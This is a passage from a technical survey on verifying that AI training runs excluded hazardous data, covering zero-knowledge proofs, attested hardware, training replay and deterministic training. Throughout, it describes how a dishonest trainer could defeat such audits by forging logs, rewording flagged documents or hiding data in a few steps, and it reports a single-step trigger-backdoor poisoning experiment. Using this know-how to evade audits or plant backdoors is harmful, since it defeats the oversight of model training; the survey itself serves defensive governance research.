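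That audit cost about ten cents per picture. At the same price, checking 15,000 documents would cost $1,500, checking 12 million would cost $1.2 million, and a full scan of 400 million would cost about $40 million. These estimates are rough and probably too low, because a good text classifier is likely to be much larger than MobileNet. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as still prohibitively expensive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. A trainer could therefore prove a small classifier's classifications of a sample, but not a large model's classifications of the whole corpus.

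Akgül and colleagues' quotas can also apply to categories of text, and could include a quota of zero for "hazardous". But the proof takes the categories from the trainer instead of running a classifier, so it can't detect a mislabelled document.

Attested hardware can run a large classifier on far more text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes "attestable audits", in which an auditor runs safety tests on a model inside a protected processor, and outsiders can confirm which model the auditor tested and under what conditions. For a corpus, the processor would sign a statement containing the Merkle root, the hash of the classifier and the number of flagged documents. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks if the parties will trust only cryptography, and attested hardware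 if they will trust a chip.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that such hardware can conceal the program as well as its input. An auditor could load a secret classifier and a trainer could load a secret corpus, without either seeing the other's. ZkAudit doesn't allow this, because the trainer runs the verifier's function and so must know it. Neither technology makes the classifier more accurate, so a corpus with a signed count of zero may still contain hazardous documents that the classifier missed.

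### Choosing a test that both sides can accept

If the classifier is public, anyone can see what the exclusion claim means and repeat the check. But a trainer with a copy can score its documents in private and reword the dangerous ones until they pass, and a language model could automate the rewording. Piktus and colleagues call the development of filters for spam and machine-written text "a never-ending arms race with its producers", and those producers usually can't even see the filter. A published classifier would also help someone with a web crawl find hazardous pages.

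A trainer can't prepare for a secret classifier in this way, but it also can't tell whether the auditor's test is fair, and the public can't judge what a pass means. The auditor can reduce these problems by publishing a hash of the classifier before the scan. This prevents the auditor from changing the test after seeing the corpus. A second expert can later inspect the classifier and check that it matches the hash.

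The test also becomes less secret with use. A trainer that fails will want to know which documents to remove, and each answer helps it work out what the test looks for. After enough answers, it could train an imitation of the test and use that to reword its documents so that they pass. An auditor could report only totals, but then an honest trainer wouldn't know which documents to remove. It seems better to reveal the flagged documents and replace the test after a few uses, although good tests are expensive to make.

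A list of dangerous documents is harder to share than a classifier, because giving it to every trainer would give many people a guide to the worst material. Hashing the list gives little protection when the documents are on the open web. An auditor could mix in harmless documents, but if 100 documents in a list of 10,000 were dangerous, a thief would need to read only about 100 documents to find each dangerous one. A list of publishable proxies, such as the papers behind the WMDP-Bio benchmark, avoids this danger, but a trainer who knew the list could remove exactly those papers and keep other material on the subject.

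Private set intersection is a partial answer. It lets two parties find out which items are on both their lists without showing each other the rest. In a common version, each side hashes its documents and masks the hashes with a secret exponent. Suppose that a dangerous paper has the hash 5 and that all the arithmetic is mod 23:

1. The auditor's secret is 3. The auditor computes $5^3 \bmod 23 = 10$ and sends 10 to the trainer.
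2. The trainer's secret is 7. The trainer computes $10^7 \bmod 23 = 14$ and sends back 14.
3. The trainer also masks every document in its corpus. If the paper is there, one of the masked values is $5^7 \bmod 23 = 17$.
4. The auditor computes $17^3 \bmod 23 = 14$, which matches the number from the second step.

The order of the two exponents makes no difference, so identical documents always produce the same number. When the numbers are large enough, neither side can work backwards from a masked value to the other's hash. The trainer learns the length of the auditor's list but not its contents. The auditor learns which listed documents are in the corpus and how many it holds in total. For 400 million documents, the trainer would send about 13 gigabytes, which is easily manageable.

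This protects the list but leaves the other weaknesses of exact matching. The two sides could compare short passages instead of whole documents, but a large corpus has hundreds of billions of short passages. A dishonest trainer could also leave out the hazardous documents when it masks its corpus, so the auditor needs proof that the masked values came from the documents behind the Merkle root. A dishonest auditor could add a rival's licensed books to the list to find out what the trainer has bought. To prevent that, a body that both sides trust could approve and sign the list beforehand.

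Fast versions of private set intersection often use 256-bit elliptic curves. Valsorda infers from the NSA's December 2026 advisory that an attack on these curves probably exists, although nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms. If that inference is right, a trainer that kept the auditor's messages might eventually recover the secret exponent and use a web crawl to identify the documents on the list. An auditor with a dangerous list should use a post-quantum version, even though it would probably be slower.

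## Checking by replay that the declared data produced the model

A trainer could pass every search of its corpus by sealing a clean corpus and training on a different one. To check that the data committed to by the Merkle root produced the weights, a verifier can replay part of the run. The verifier starts from a saved checkpoint, trains on the data that the record lists for the next few steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

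A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show how this works. It predicts a number $y$ by multiplying $w$ by another number $x$. Suppose that $w$ is 1 and that, according to the record, the next batch was the pair $x = 2$, $y = 6$. With half the squared difference as the error and a step size of 0.1, the training rule gives:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.1 \times x(wx - y) = 1 - 0.1 \times 2 \times (2 - 6) = 1.8$$

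If the trainer secretly added the pair $x = 1$, $y = 5$ to the batch, the next checkpoint would be 2.2. A verifier who replayed the step would get 1.8 and know that the record was false.

However, the pair $x = 1$, $y = 9$ also takes the weight from 1 to 1.8. A trainer who used that pair could declare the first pair instead, and the replay would match. With billions of weights, an exact match is much harder to arrange, but most replay schemes accept near matches, so a forger needs only a near match.

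### Proof-of-learning and how researchers broke it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced replay mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real trainer could produce a log of the training run, which a thief could not do without redoing the work. The log contains checkpoints saved at regular intervals, the identities and hashes of the data used between them, and settings such as the step size. A verifier retrains the model over some of the intervals and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones.

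The distance between the replayed and recorded weights is rarely zero, because processors round numbers differently. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the verifier sets a threshold above the rounding error but far below the distance between two runs with different random choices. To save computation, Jia and colleagues replayed the intervals in which the weights had changed most.

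An attack paper, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), appeared within five months. As Choi and colleagues describe the attack, a forger can choose starting weights that look random but are close to the finished model. The forger can also make small changes to ordinary training data so that each training step moves the weights towards the finished model.

The threshold is also a weakness, because a distance reduces a huge set of weights to one number and many different checkpoints can fall below the threshold, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes the forgery that matters most for exclusion claims, in which the forger replaces documents in the log with others that produce almost the same updates. A trainer who had used a hazardous paper could then show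 a log without it. Choi and colleagues note that researchers have forged such logs only for small networks. Still, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists attack-resistant proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem and says that a solution depends on a better understanding of how training works.

Proof-of-learning also has to meet a weaker requirement than proof of an exclusion claim. It only has to stop forgeries that use less computation than the original training, since a thief willing to use more might as well train a new model. A trainer hiding hazardous data has already completed the training run and may be willing to use as much computation again on the forgery.

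### Deriving the run from the dataset

Choi and colleagues therefore set the stricter standard described in the first section, which they call proof-of-training-data. It must hold however much feasible computation the trainer uses to deceive the verifier. It requires that invented checkpoints fail the verifier's tests and that the trainer be unable to find a second dataset that would produce the same weights if actually used for training.

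To meet the second requirement, the trainer uses the dataset itself to make the run's random choices. It hashes every document, joins the hashes together and hashes the result to get a seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents and $\circ$ is concatenation. The trainer picks $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the documents.

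In the one-weight example, the forger could choose $y = 9$ only because they knew the weight was 1 when that pair came up. Under this scheme, changing one character of one document changes the seed, and with it the order of the whole dataset and the starting weights. The forger no longer knows what the weights will be when the altered document comes up and can only guess and check. Choi and colleagues concede that someone might one day design documents that push almost any model in a chosen direction, but they know of no way to do it.

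A trainer that adds data during a run can derive a new seed for each addition. The scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until the model has attempted its tasks. It also doesn't stop a trainer from following the declared order while also training on batches from a second, undeclared dataset.

### Testing what the model has just read

Replaying a segment of training is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test to run on every segment. They found that a language model briefly does better on documents it has just trained on. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure this memorisation as:

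$$M(d, W) = \text{average error on unseen documents} - \text{error on } d$$

As a made-up example, suppose a checkpoint has an average error of 3.30 on unseen documents and 3.28 on a declared document, so $M$ is 0.02. At the next checkpoint, the average is still 3.30, but the error on the declared document falls to 3.20, so $M$ rises to 0.10. A jump like this, averaged over many documents, is evidence that the model trained on them between the two checkpoints. If the trainer invented the second checkpoint, there should be no jump.

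The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Average memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it and then faded gradually. The researchers found the same pattern in the published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and it was clearer in the larger models. Testing 1% of the data in each segment was enough. The new tests took 1.3% of the training compute, assuming that scoring a document takes a third as much compute as training on it. This figure excludes the compute needed to replay any segment that looks suspicious.

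The test detected a log that joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, because the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. It also detected fake checkpoints made by averaging two real ones, and could flag segments in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. *SciCheck* (2026) adds a check for a forger who fills a gap in the log with copies of earlier checkpoints. It compares each checkpoint with the one from exactly one pass through the data earlier, because honest training never produces the same checkpoint twice.

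But undeclared data is what makes an exclusion claim false, and the verifier can't test for memorisation of documents it doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, the memorisation test did not detect it. The addition was still detectable because the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining it on the declared data alone produced noticeably different weights.

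The smallest addition in that experiment was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens of computer code. This is about 250 times the 100,000 tokens of medical papers that restored a filtered model's predictions in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. A trainer can also hide the unusual movement by leaving out as much declared data as it adds. Choi and colleagues say that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments, and that they can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger). This nearly rules out using replay to support an exclusion claim, because the trainer might need to hide only a few dozen hazardous documents.

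### The odds of catching one step

Instead of looking for suspicious segments, a verifier can replay steps at random. If the verifier replays a share $p$ of all steps, and $k$ steps used undeclared data, the chance of replaying at least one of those $k$ is:

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Steps with undeclared data | 1% of steps replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
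| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 65 | 48% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A verifier who replays 1% of the training steps will probably catch a trainer who spreads undeclared data over 300 steps, but has only a 1% chance of catching one who puts it all in a single step.

A single training step can hold thousands of documents. Open-1B, a language model described below, trained on 4.7 million tokens in most steps, or about 3,480 documents at its average of 1,356 tokens each. A hundred hazardous documents would have taken up less than 3% of such a step. Even the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack would fit into 65 of these steps, which would give the trainer slightly more than a 50% chance of escaping detection.

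A single training step can change a model's behaviour, though the model may not learn much from seeing a hundred documents once, in one small update to its weights. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) gave small chat models one training step in which some of the examples taught them to refuse any request containing a trigger. With a tenth of the batch poisoned, a one-billion-parameter Llama model refused 56% of requests with the trigger, up from 0.2%, although the results varied widely between runs. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, it refused 88%. These results do not show that one step can teach a model a laboratory protocol.

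A dishonest trainer could also train on hazardous text for thousands of updates between two recorded states, then log them all as one ordinary step. Random replay would still catch this only 1% of the time. But the weights would probably move much further than in neighbouring steps, so the verifier should also replay the steps with the largest movements, as Jia and colleagues did. The trainer could make each movement smaller by spreading the extra updates over more steps, but random replay would then be more likely to catch it. A small amount of hazardous data in a few steps is most likely to escape both checks, and the memorisation test misses this case too.

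### A fingerprint for every step

Storing a full checkpoint after every step, so that a verifier can replay any of them, would take an enormous amount of space. *Training Witnesses* avoids this by having a program on the trainer's own machines do the replaying during the run. For each step, the program writes a signed entry that contains:

- a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step
- a hash of the optimiser state, which consists of running averages that the training software keeps alongside the weights
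- the two hashes of the data batch described in the section on commitments

Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, and each step must start from the state where the previous step ended.

The program records the outcome of a step before deciding whether to replay it. It bases this decision on a random number derived from the entry, so the trainer can't know in advance which steps are safe to falsify. In the experiments, the program replayed 1% of steps.

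The fingerprint has to be quick to compute, so the program combines the numbers in each row of each weight matrix in several fixed, random ways and hashes the results. Suppose a row contains the weights 3, 1 and 4, and the only combination doubles the first and third weights, adds the second, and divides the total by 3. The result is 5. Changing any one weight changes the result, but raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 2 leaves it at 5. Liu and Sharma prove that with $l$ random combinations, a change must alter at least $l + 1$ of a row's weights to leave the fingerprint the same.

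They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, on two processors, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected added, removed and swapped data with near certainty at the amounts that matter for poisoning a model, and the measured rates closely matched the theory. However, the experiments spread the changes evenly over the run, so they confirm the favourable end of the table above but don't test the case in which all the undeclared data is in one step.

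The soundness theorem in *Training Witnesses* is less reassuring than the experiments. Leaving out negligible terms, it says that the verifier accepts a record with $k$ false steps with a probability of at most:

$$\left(1 - p\,\frac{g}{N}\right)^k$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights a change must touch to leave the fingerprint unaltered. Since $g$ can't be larger than $N$, the bound for one false step is at least 99% when $p$ is 1%, which agrees with the simple arithmetic. For 300 false steps, the bound falls to 5% only if $g$ equals $N$, and in practice $g$ is far smaller. If a hidden change had to touch 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the theorem would guarantee only about a one in 670,000 chance of catching cheating that involved 300 false steps.

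The guarantee is weak because, when a change doesn't alter the fingerprint, the replay compares only one randomly chosen weight. To exploit this, a trainer would have to alter the weights without changing the fingerprint and leave the optimiser state exactly as honest training would. Ordinary training on undeclared text would also change the optimiser state, which the replay compares in full, so the 1% chance per step applies. Liu and Sharma tried to alter the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but every change that meaningfully affected the model's output also changed the fingerprint. The simple arithmetic is probably a fair guide in practice, but nobody has proved that it holds against a determined trainer.

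The system's guarantees also depend on what the trainer discloses. The verifier must be able to see the training data for Liu and Sharma's system to protect against a trainer who falsely claims to have withheld a document. If the trainer releases only the weights, the system offers a narrower check that a disclosed set of test questions was not in the training data. A commercial trainer that keeps its corpus secret therefore can't use the system to prove a general exclusion claim to the public, though it might be able to prove one to an auditor who is allowed to see the data. The verifier also needs the initial weights, and if those came from another model, the certificate doesn't show what data that model was trained on.

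The replay runs on the trainer's machines, so there has to be a way to ensure that the trainer hasn't tampered with it. The formal proof assumes a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. The fast version, which produced the 19% figure, instead uses a program with deliberately scrambled code and assumes that the trainer can't modify it, imitate it or extract its keys. In a test, an AI coding agent failed to forge a certificate in eight hours, but a large company or a government would have far more time. Liu and Sharma, who ran the test, call it a minimal exercise and don't claim that the scrambled program is fully secure.

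A trainer could store hazardous text inside the training software, which the data hashes would not cover. To close this loophole, the system measures the size of the compiled software, which would have to be very large to contain much text.

### Rounding errors and exact replay

Outsiders who replay steps on their own machines don't have to trust a program on the trainer's computers, but they do have to deal with differences in rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

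A graphics processor splits a long sum into thousands of parts that it adds at the same time, and different models of processor split it differently. An honest verifier with different hardware therefore gets slightly different weights, and the differences build up from step to step. Verifiers have to tolerate these differences, and *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* explains that forgers can exploit that tolerance. It proposes that the trainer give the verifier extra information that removes the effect of the different hardware.

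Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, instead made every machine do the arithmetic the same way. They work at Gensyn, which wants to let anyone sell computing power for AI and so needs to check the work of suppliers it doesn't trust. Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on every type of processor. It also fixes when to round in a combined multiplication and addition, treats extremely small numbers as zero because Apple's chips do so, and calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the corpus, however many processors share the work.

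They used this software to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps on 48 processors. They recorded a hash of the model's state at every step, and published the full corpus, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. They had to restart the run from an earlier checkpoint six times because of engineering problems, and each time they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the restart.

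An auditor can rerun a step on a single graphics processor, or even an Apple laptop, by doing each of the 48 processors' shares of the work in turn. If the hash differs at all, the published record is wrong. Because the match must be exact, the check would catch even one undeclared document in a batch of thousands.

Replaying the entire run would take as much computation as training did, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the job among many volunteers. The 80,957 steps fall into 810 intervals between checkpoints. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 processors, so one interval should take roughly a day and a half on a single processor of the same kind, and much longer on a laptop. If 810 honest volunteers each replayed a different interval, they would check every step. If only 81 did so, choosing their intervals at random, a single false step would have a 90% chance of escaping detection.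 Anyone could still replay the remaining intervals years later, so the trainer would continue to risk being caught.

Exact reproducibility slows training a great deal. Without hashing, the Open-1B software was 5.2 times slower on 48 processors than an optimised version in PyTorch, the standard software for training models, and 6.8 times slower on eight. With hashing, it was about 6.7 times slower on 48 processors. These comparisons used 8-bit arithmetic in Open-1B and 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch. When both used 16 bits, on eight processors, Open-1B was 12.2 times slower. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the delay from hashing, but a trainer competing to build the most capable model would hardly accept a slowdown even half this large.

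Open-1B also doesn't come with an exclusion claim. Its developers added three filters of their own to public datasets, for educational quality, licences and empty files, and none of these targets hazardous content. The record can show exactly which documents shaped the model, and anyone can search those documents for hazards.

### Comparing less than the whole model

Two other schemes are designed to reduce the computation each replay needs or to tolerate ordinary hardware. One, by Seddik and colleagues, retrains only the model's last layers, which they found especially sensitive to poisoned data. Checking a step this way was up to three times faster than training on it. For most of their models, checking the last layer alone was enough to detect a batch in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, but for the Llama model the share had to reach 50% unless they checked more layers. A hundred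 documents would make up less than 3% of an Open-1B step, well below any share they tested. The method also requires identical hardware and becomes less reliable when one check covers several steps.

To allow for differences between hardware, *OVIG* replayed honest training on ten types of processor and recorded the differences in the gradients, which are the shifts that the training rule calculates from a batch. It set the boundary for honest training at three times the largest differences. It uses gradients rather than weights because some common training operations shrink the traces that cheating leaves in the weights. After the provider has committed to its checkpoints, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals and rejects the run if any difference exceeds the boundary.

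None of the attacks in the *OVIG* experiments got past this check, including one designed with full knowledge of the boundary. That same attack got past both proof-of-learning and the memorisation test of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting. With intervals of 2,000 steps, the check added 14.3% to the computation. However, *OVIG* covers only post-training, and only deviations large enough to show in the gradients. An undeclared batch near the start of a 2,000-step interval may have left little trace by the end.

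The scheme also assumes a customer who supplies the data and distrusts the trainer. For an exclusion claim, the trainer is the suspect, so a verifier would have to take over the customer's role and set the boundary. To deter cheating, the trainer pays a deposit, which it loses if the committee rejects the run. If the chance of detection is 1%, the deposit and the lost payment together must exceed 99 times what the trainer would gain by cheating.

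| Method | What the verifier compares | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Errors on declared documents, then weights | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any replay |
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints and optimiser states | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Hashes of the full state | 1.6 billion | Training 5 to 7 times slower |
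| Seddik and colleagues | Weights of the last layers | 1.5 billion | As little as a third of a training step for each step checked |
| *OVIG* | Gradients | 4 billion, partly frozen | 14.3% more computation |

All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and the costs may not grow in proportion to size.

### Choosing which steps to replay

A verifier that can replay only some training steps can improve its odds of catching a discrepancy by sampling some steps at a higher rate than others. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, sorts steps into groups according to measurements recorded during training, then draws a random sample from each group. The verifier can then check more of the unusual steps, while ordinary-looking ones still have some chance of being replayed.

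The last steps of a run deserve particular attention because memorisation fades as training continues. A trainer who wanted hazardous material to stay in the model would probably add it near the end, as the fine-tuning attacks did. The memorisation test is also weaker there, because each step changes the model less. For Open-1B, replaying all of the last 5% of steps and 1% of the rest would take about 10% of the training compute, because the batches in those last steps were twice the usual size. With exact replay, this would be certain to catch even one undeclared document in the final 4,000 steps. A single undeclared document in the middle of the run would still have a 99% chance of going undetected. None of these experiments measured how much a model retains from a hundred documents that appeared once, halfway through training.

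The verifier also has to confirm that the released weights match the last state in the record. Otherwise the trainer could do a short extra run after the recorded one.

Only replaying the entire training run is sure to catch a single false step. Choi and colleagues calculate that a government doing this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Volunteers can share the work for Open-1B because its corpus and checkpoints are public. A developer that keeps both secret would have to admit auditors to a secure cluster and pay for the processors they use, or find a way to prove each step without revealing the data.

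## Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

A trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a training step correctly without revealing the corpus or the weights. The trainer commits to the corpus and to the weights before and after the step, and proves that applying the agreed training rule to the recorded batch turns the first set of weights into the second. Each step must start from the commitment that ended the previous one, so the proofs form a chain from the initial weights to the finished model. Some systems can combine the whole chain into one short proof.

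### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a training step consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. A verifier can check such a product much faster than a computer can calculate it. Suppose the trainer claims that:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

After the trainer has committed to this answer, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 16 and 22, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 60 and 136. Multiplying the claimed answer by 2 and 1 also gives 60 and 136, so the answer passes. If the trainer had written 23 instead of 22, the last calculation would have given 61 and 136. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a trillion multiplications, while this check, known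 as Freivalds' algorithm, takes 300 million.

Most proof systems for large models use a related method, sumcheck, which also works on committed numbers that the verifier never sees. For steps that aren't multiplication, the trainer and verifier agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

The verifier can check a finished proof in milliseconds to several seconds, but the trainer needs far longer to make one. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), making a proof is slow because it uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, often 256 bits long, while AI processors are fast only with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The trainer also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one processor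 only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

### What researchers have proved so far

Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026) and Xia and colleagues have collected the published proving times, which are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware.

| System | Model | Weights that training changes | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | All | Up to 328 seconds, for one picture |
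| Kaizen | Image model, 10.1 million | All | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | A small add-on | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model, size not given | A small add-on | 17 to 31 seconds |

An older system, zkDL, also proved full training steps for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Kaizen would take 2.3 years to prove 80,957 steps, the number in the Open-1B run, for a model about 160 times smaller than Open-1B.

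VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning handle much larger models because they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. But proving a training step in VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Pretraining would be harder still, because all the weights change at every step and the trainer would have to commit to them again each time. VeriLoRA commits to the frozen weights once, which takes between 156 and 554 seconds, and reuses that commitment at every step.

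Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the system by Akgül and colleagues whose quotas were described earlier, is the fastest of the four. If each of its steps covered one passage of 2,048 tokens, proving 400 billion tokens would still take about a century on its two to four processors. To reduce the computation that proofs need, Akgül and colleagues replaced some of the model's functions with approximations. This raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%, meaning it predicted text slightly less well.

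The zkLLMPoT system takes far less computation. The trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. Liang and colleagues estimate that the main operations take about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long training took. Although PoT is short for "proof of training", the system does not prove how a model was trained, and they warn against reading its certificate as a guarantee of the model's provenance.

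### A design for proving a pretraining run

All the systems that prove training steps prove a slightly different calculation from the one AI processors normally perform. Ordinary training rounds the result of each operation, and this rounding can make an honest trainer fail a check that uses Freivalds' algorithm or sumcheck. Both methods need exact arithmetic, so researchers first convert the model to whole numbers.

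Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the rounded calculation itself, for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Nobody has built the system. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the Merkle root of the dataset, the Merkle root of the initial weights, and a private description of the training procedure.
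2. The auditor installs taps on the cables between the machines in the cluster. Each tap hashes the traffic that passes through it. Without this outside witness, the trainer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.
3. At every step, the trainer's processors compute six Merkle roots for each layer of the model, which fix the main intermediate results, and add them to a public chain of hashes.
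4. At the start, the auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one full step on them from the initial weights and proves that it followed the declared procedure. This "genesis proof" ties the procedure to a real computation.
5. Before training, the auditor also commits to a secret random number. Once the auditor has signed the end of the hash chain, so that the trainer can no longer change it, the auditor reveals the number, which determines the steps to check. The trainer reruns those steps and proves that the results match the published roots and the hashes from the taps.

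The trainer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a cap on total computation or on the share of documents that a classifier flags. Every later proof then has to show that the run is still within those limits.

Since Freivalds' algorithm fails on rounded numbers, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and the trainer proves that they are right. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all the chosen ones are right is at most about $10^{-20}$. Proving one step this way takes roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to prove every entry.

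### What it might cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a training run that costs $100 million:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making every calculation repeatable | $1.6 to 8.2 million |
| Hashing the intermediate results | $0.5 to 1.5 million |
| Proofs for about 10,600 challenges, nearly all of them small | $326,000 |
| Total | $2 to 10 million, or 2% to 10% |

They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. These are all estimates for an unbuilt system, and only the estimated slowdown from making training repeatable is based on measurements of real training. Those measurements used a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors, and the slowdown rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the passages of text became four times longer. Splitting each layer across several processors, which is common in large runs, would slow training further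 until someone writes new software for it.

Even 8.2% seems low compared with Open-1B, which trained five to seven times slower than normal. The main reason is probably that Open-1B had to give identical results on every type of processor, whereas this design only needs results to be repeatable on one type. However, this design would require engineers to describe each new chip's rounding behaviour to the proof system by hand.

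### Does it prove exclusion?

Network taps would catch undeclared training steps, which replay can miss. Every step produces traffic between the machines, so a simple count would reveal any extra steps. A trainer would then have to hide undeclared data inside declared steps.

The auditor would find it there only by checking the right step. By the formula in the proposal, seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a trainer who used twice as much data as it declared. For the amount of text in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack, about one part in 1,800, the same chance would require about 8,300 checks. The amount in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment would fill about half of one step in a run of 100,000, so an auditor who checked 1,000 steps would have a 1% chance of finding it, the same as with replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their protocol as "detection-grade".

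Checking every step would close the gap, but a full proof of one step would cost an estimated $14,000. Proving 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of the training run.

The design also doesn't yet show that the initial weights were random. A trainer could start from a model already trained on hazardous documents, commit to its weights as $W_0$, and pass every check. Deriving the starting weights from a public seed, as Choi and colleagues suggested for replay, would probably solve this. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a workable version still needs detailed rules for how the seed produces the weights.

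This also explains much of their disagreement with *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which describes zero-knowledge proofs as promising but currently impractical for the largest models. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues cite an overhead of about 500,000 times the computation used in training, and say the proofs would compromise the secrecy of the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that this fairly describes existing methods. They get their much lower figure largely by proving only a small sample of the work. A sample can support a claim about how much computation a run used, because a trainer can hardly hide a large excess in a few steps. Baker and colleagues' pessimism still seems right for a claim that a run used no hazardous documents at all.

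### Thirteen unsolved problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 problems that somebody has to solve before the system can work as intended:

| Area | Problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking rounded matrix products; a cheaper proof of each multiplication; a proof of backpropagation |
| Repeatable training | A repeatable version of the slowest operation with under 5% delay; a standard way to describe each chip's rounding |
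| Outside witnesses | A tap with an open design that keeps up with the network; a way to match traffic to the model's numbers; a witness for traffic inside each machine; a test that tells hardware faults from cheating |
| Other kinds of training | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs spread over several data centres |
| Tools | Software that turns ordinary training code into the formal description |

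Some of these limit what the design could cover today. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, include some of the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Hardware faults would probably cause between 100 and 1,000 silent calculation errors in a run of this size. An honest trainer could therefore fail an exact check, which would let a dishonest trainer blame a failed check on a fault.

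Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how each weight should change, the riskiest problem. They say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with even a million parameters, but Kaizen did this for 10.1 million. Their own paper cites zkDL, with tens of millions, and VeriLoRA, which proves backpropagation through models of up to 13 billion parameters but updates only a small add-on. Their fuller statement of the problem is consistent with these results, because it asks for a proof that covers a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and exactly matches the processor's rounded arithmetic. The earlier systems all used whole-number versions of their models. If proving the rounded arithmetic turns out to be impossible, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol.

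### From measured code to a signed statement

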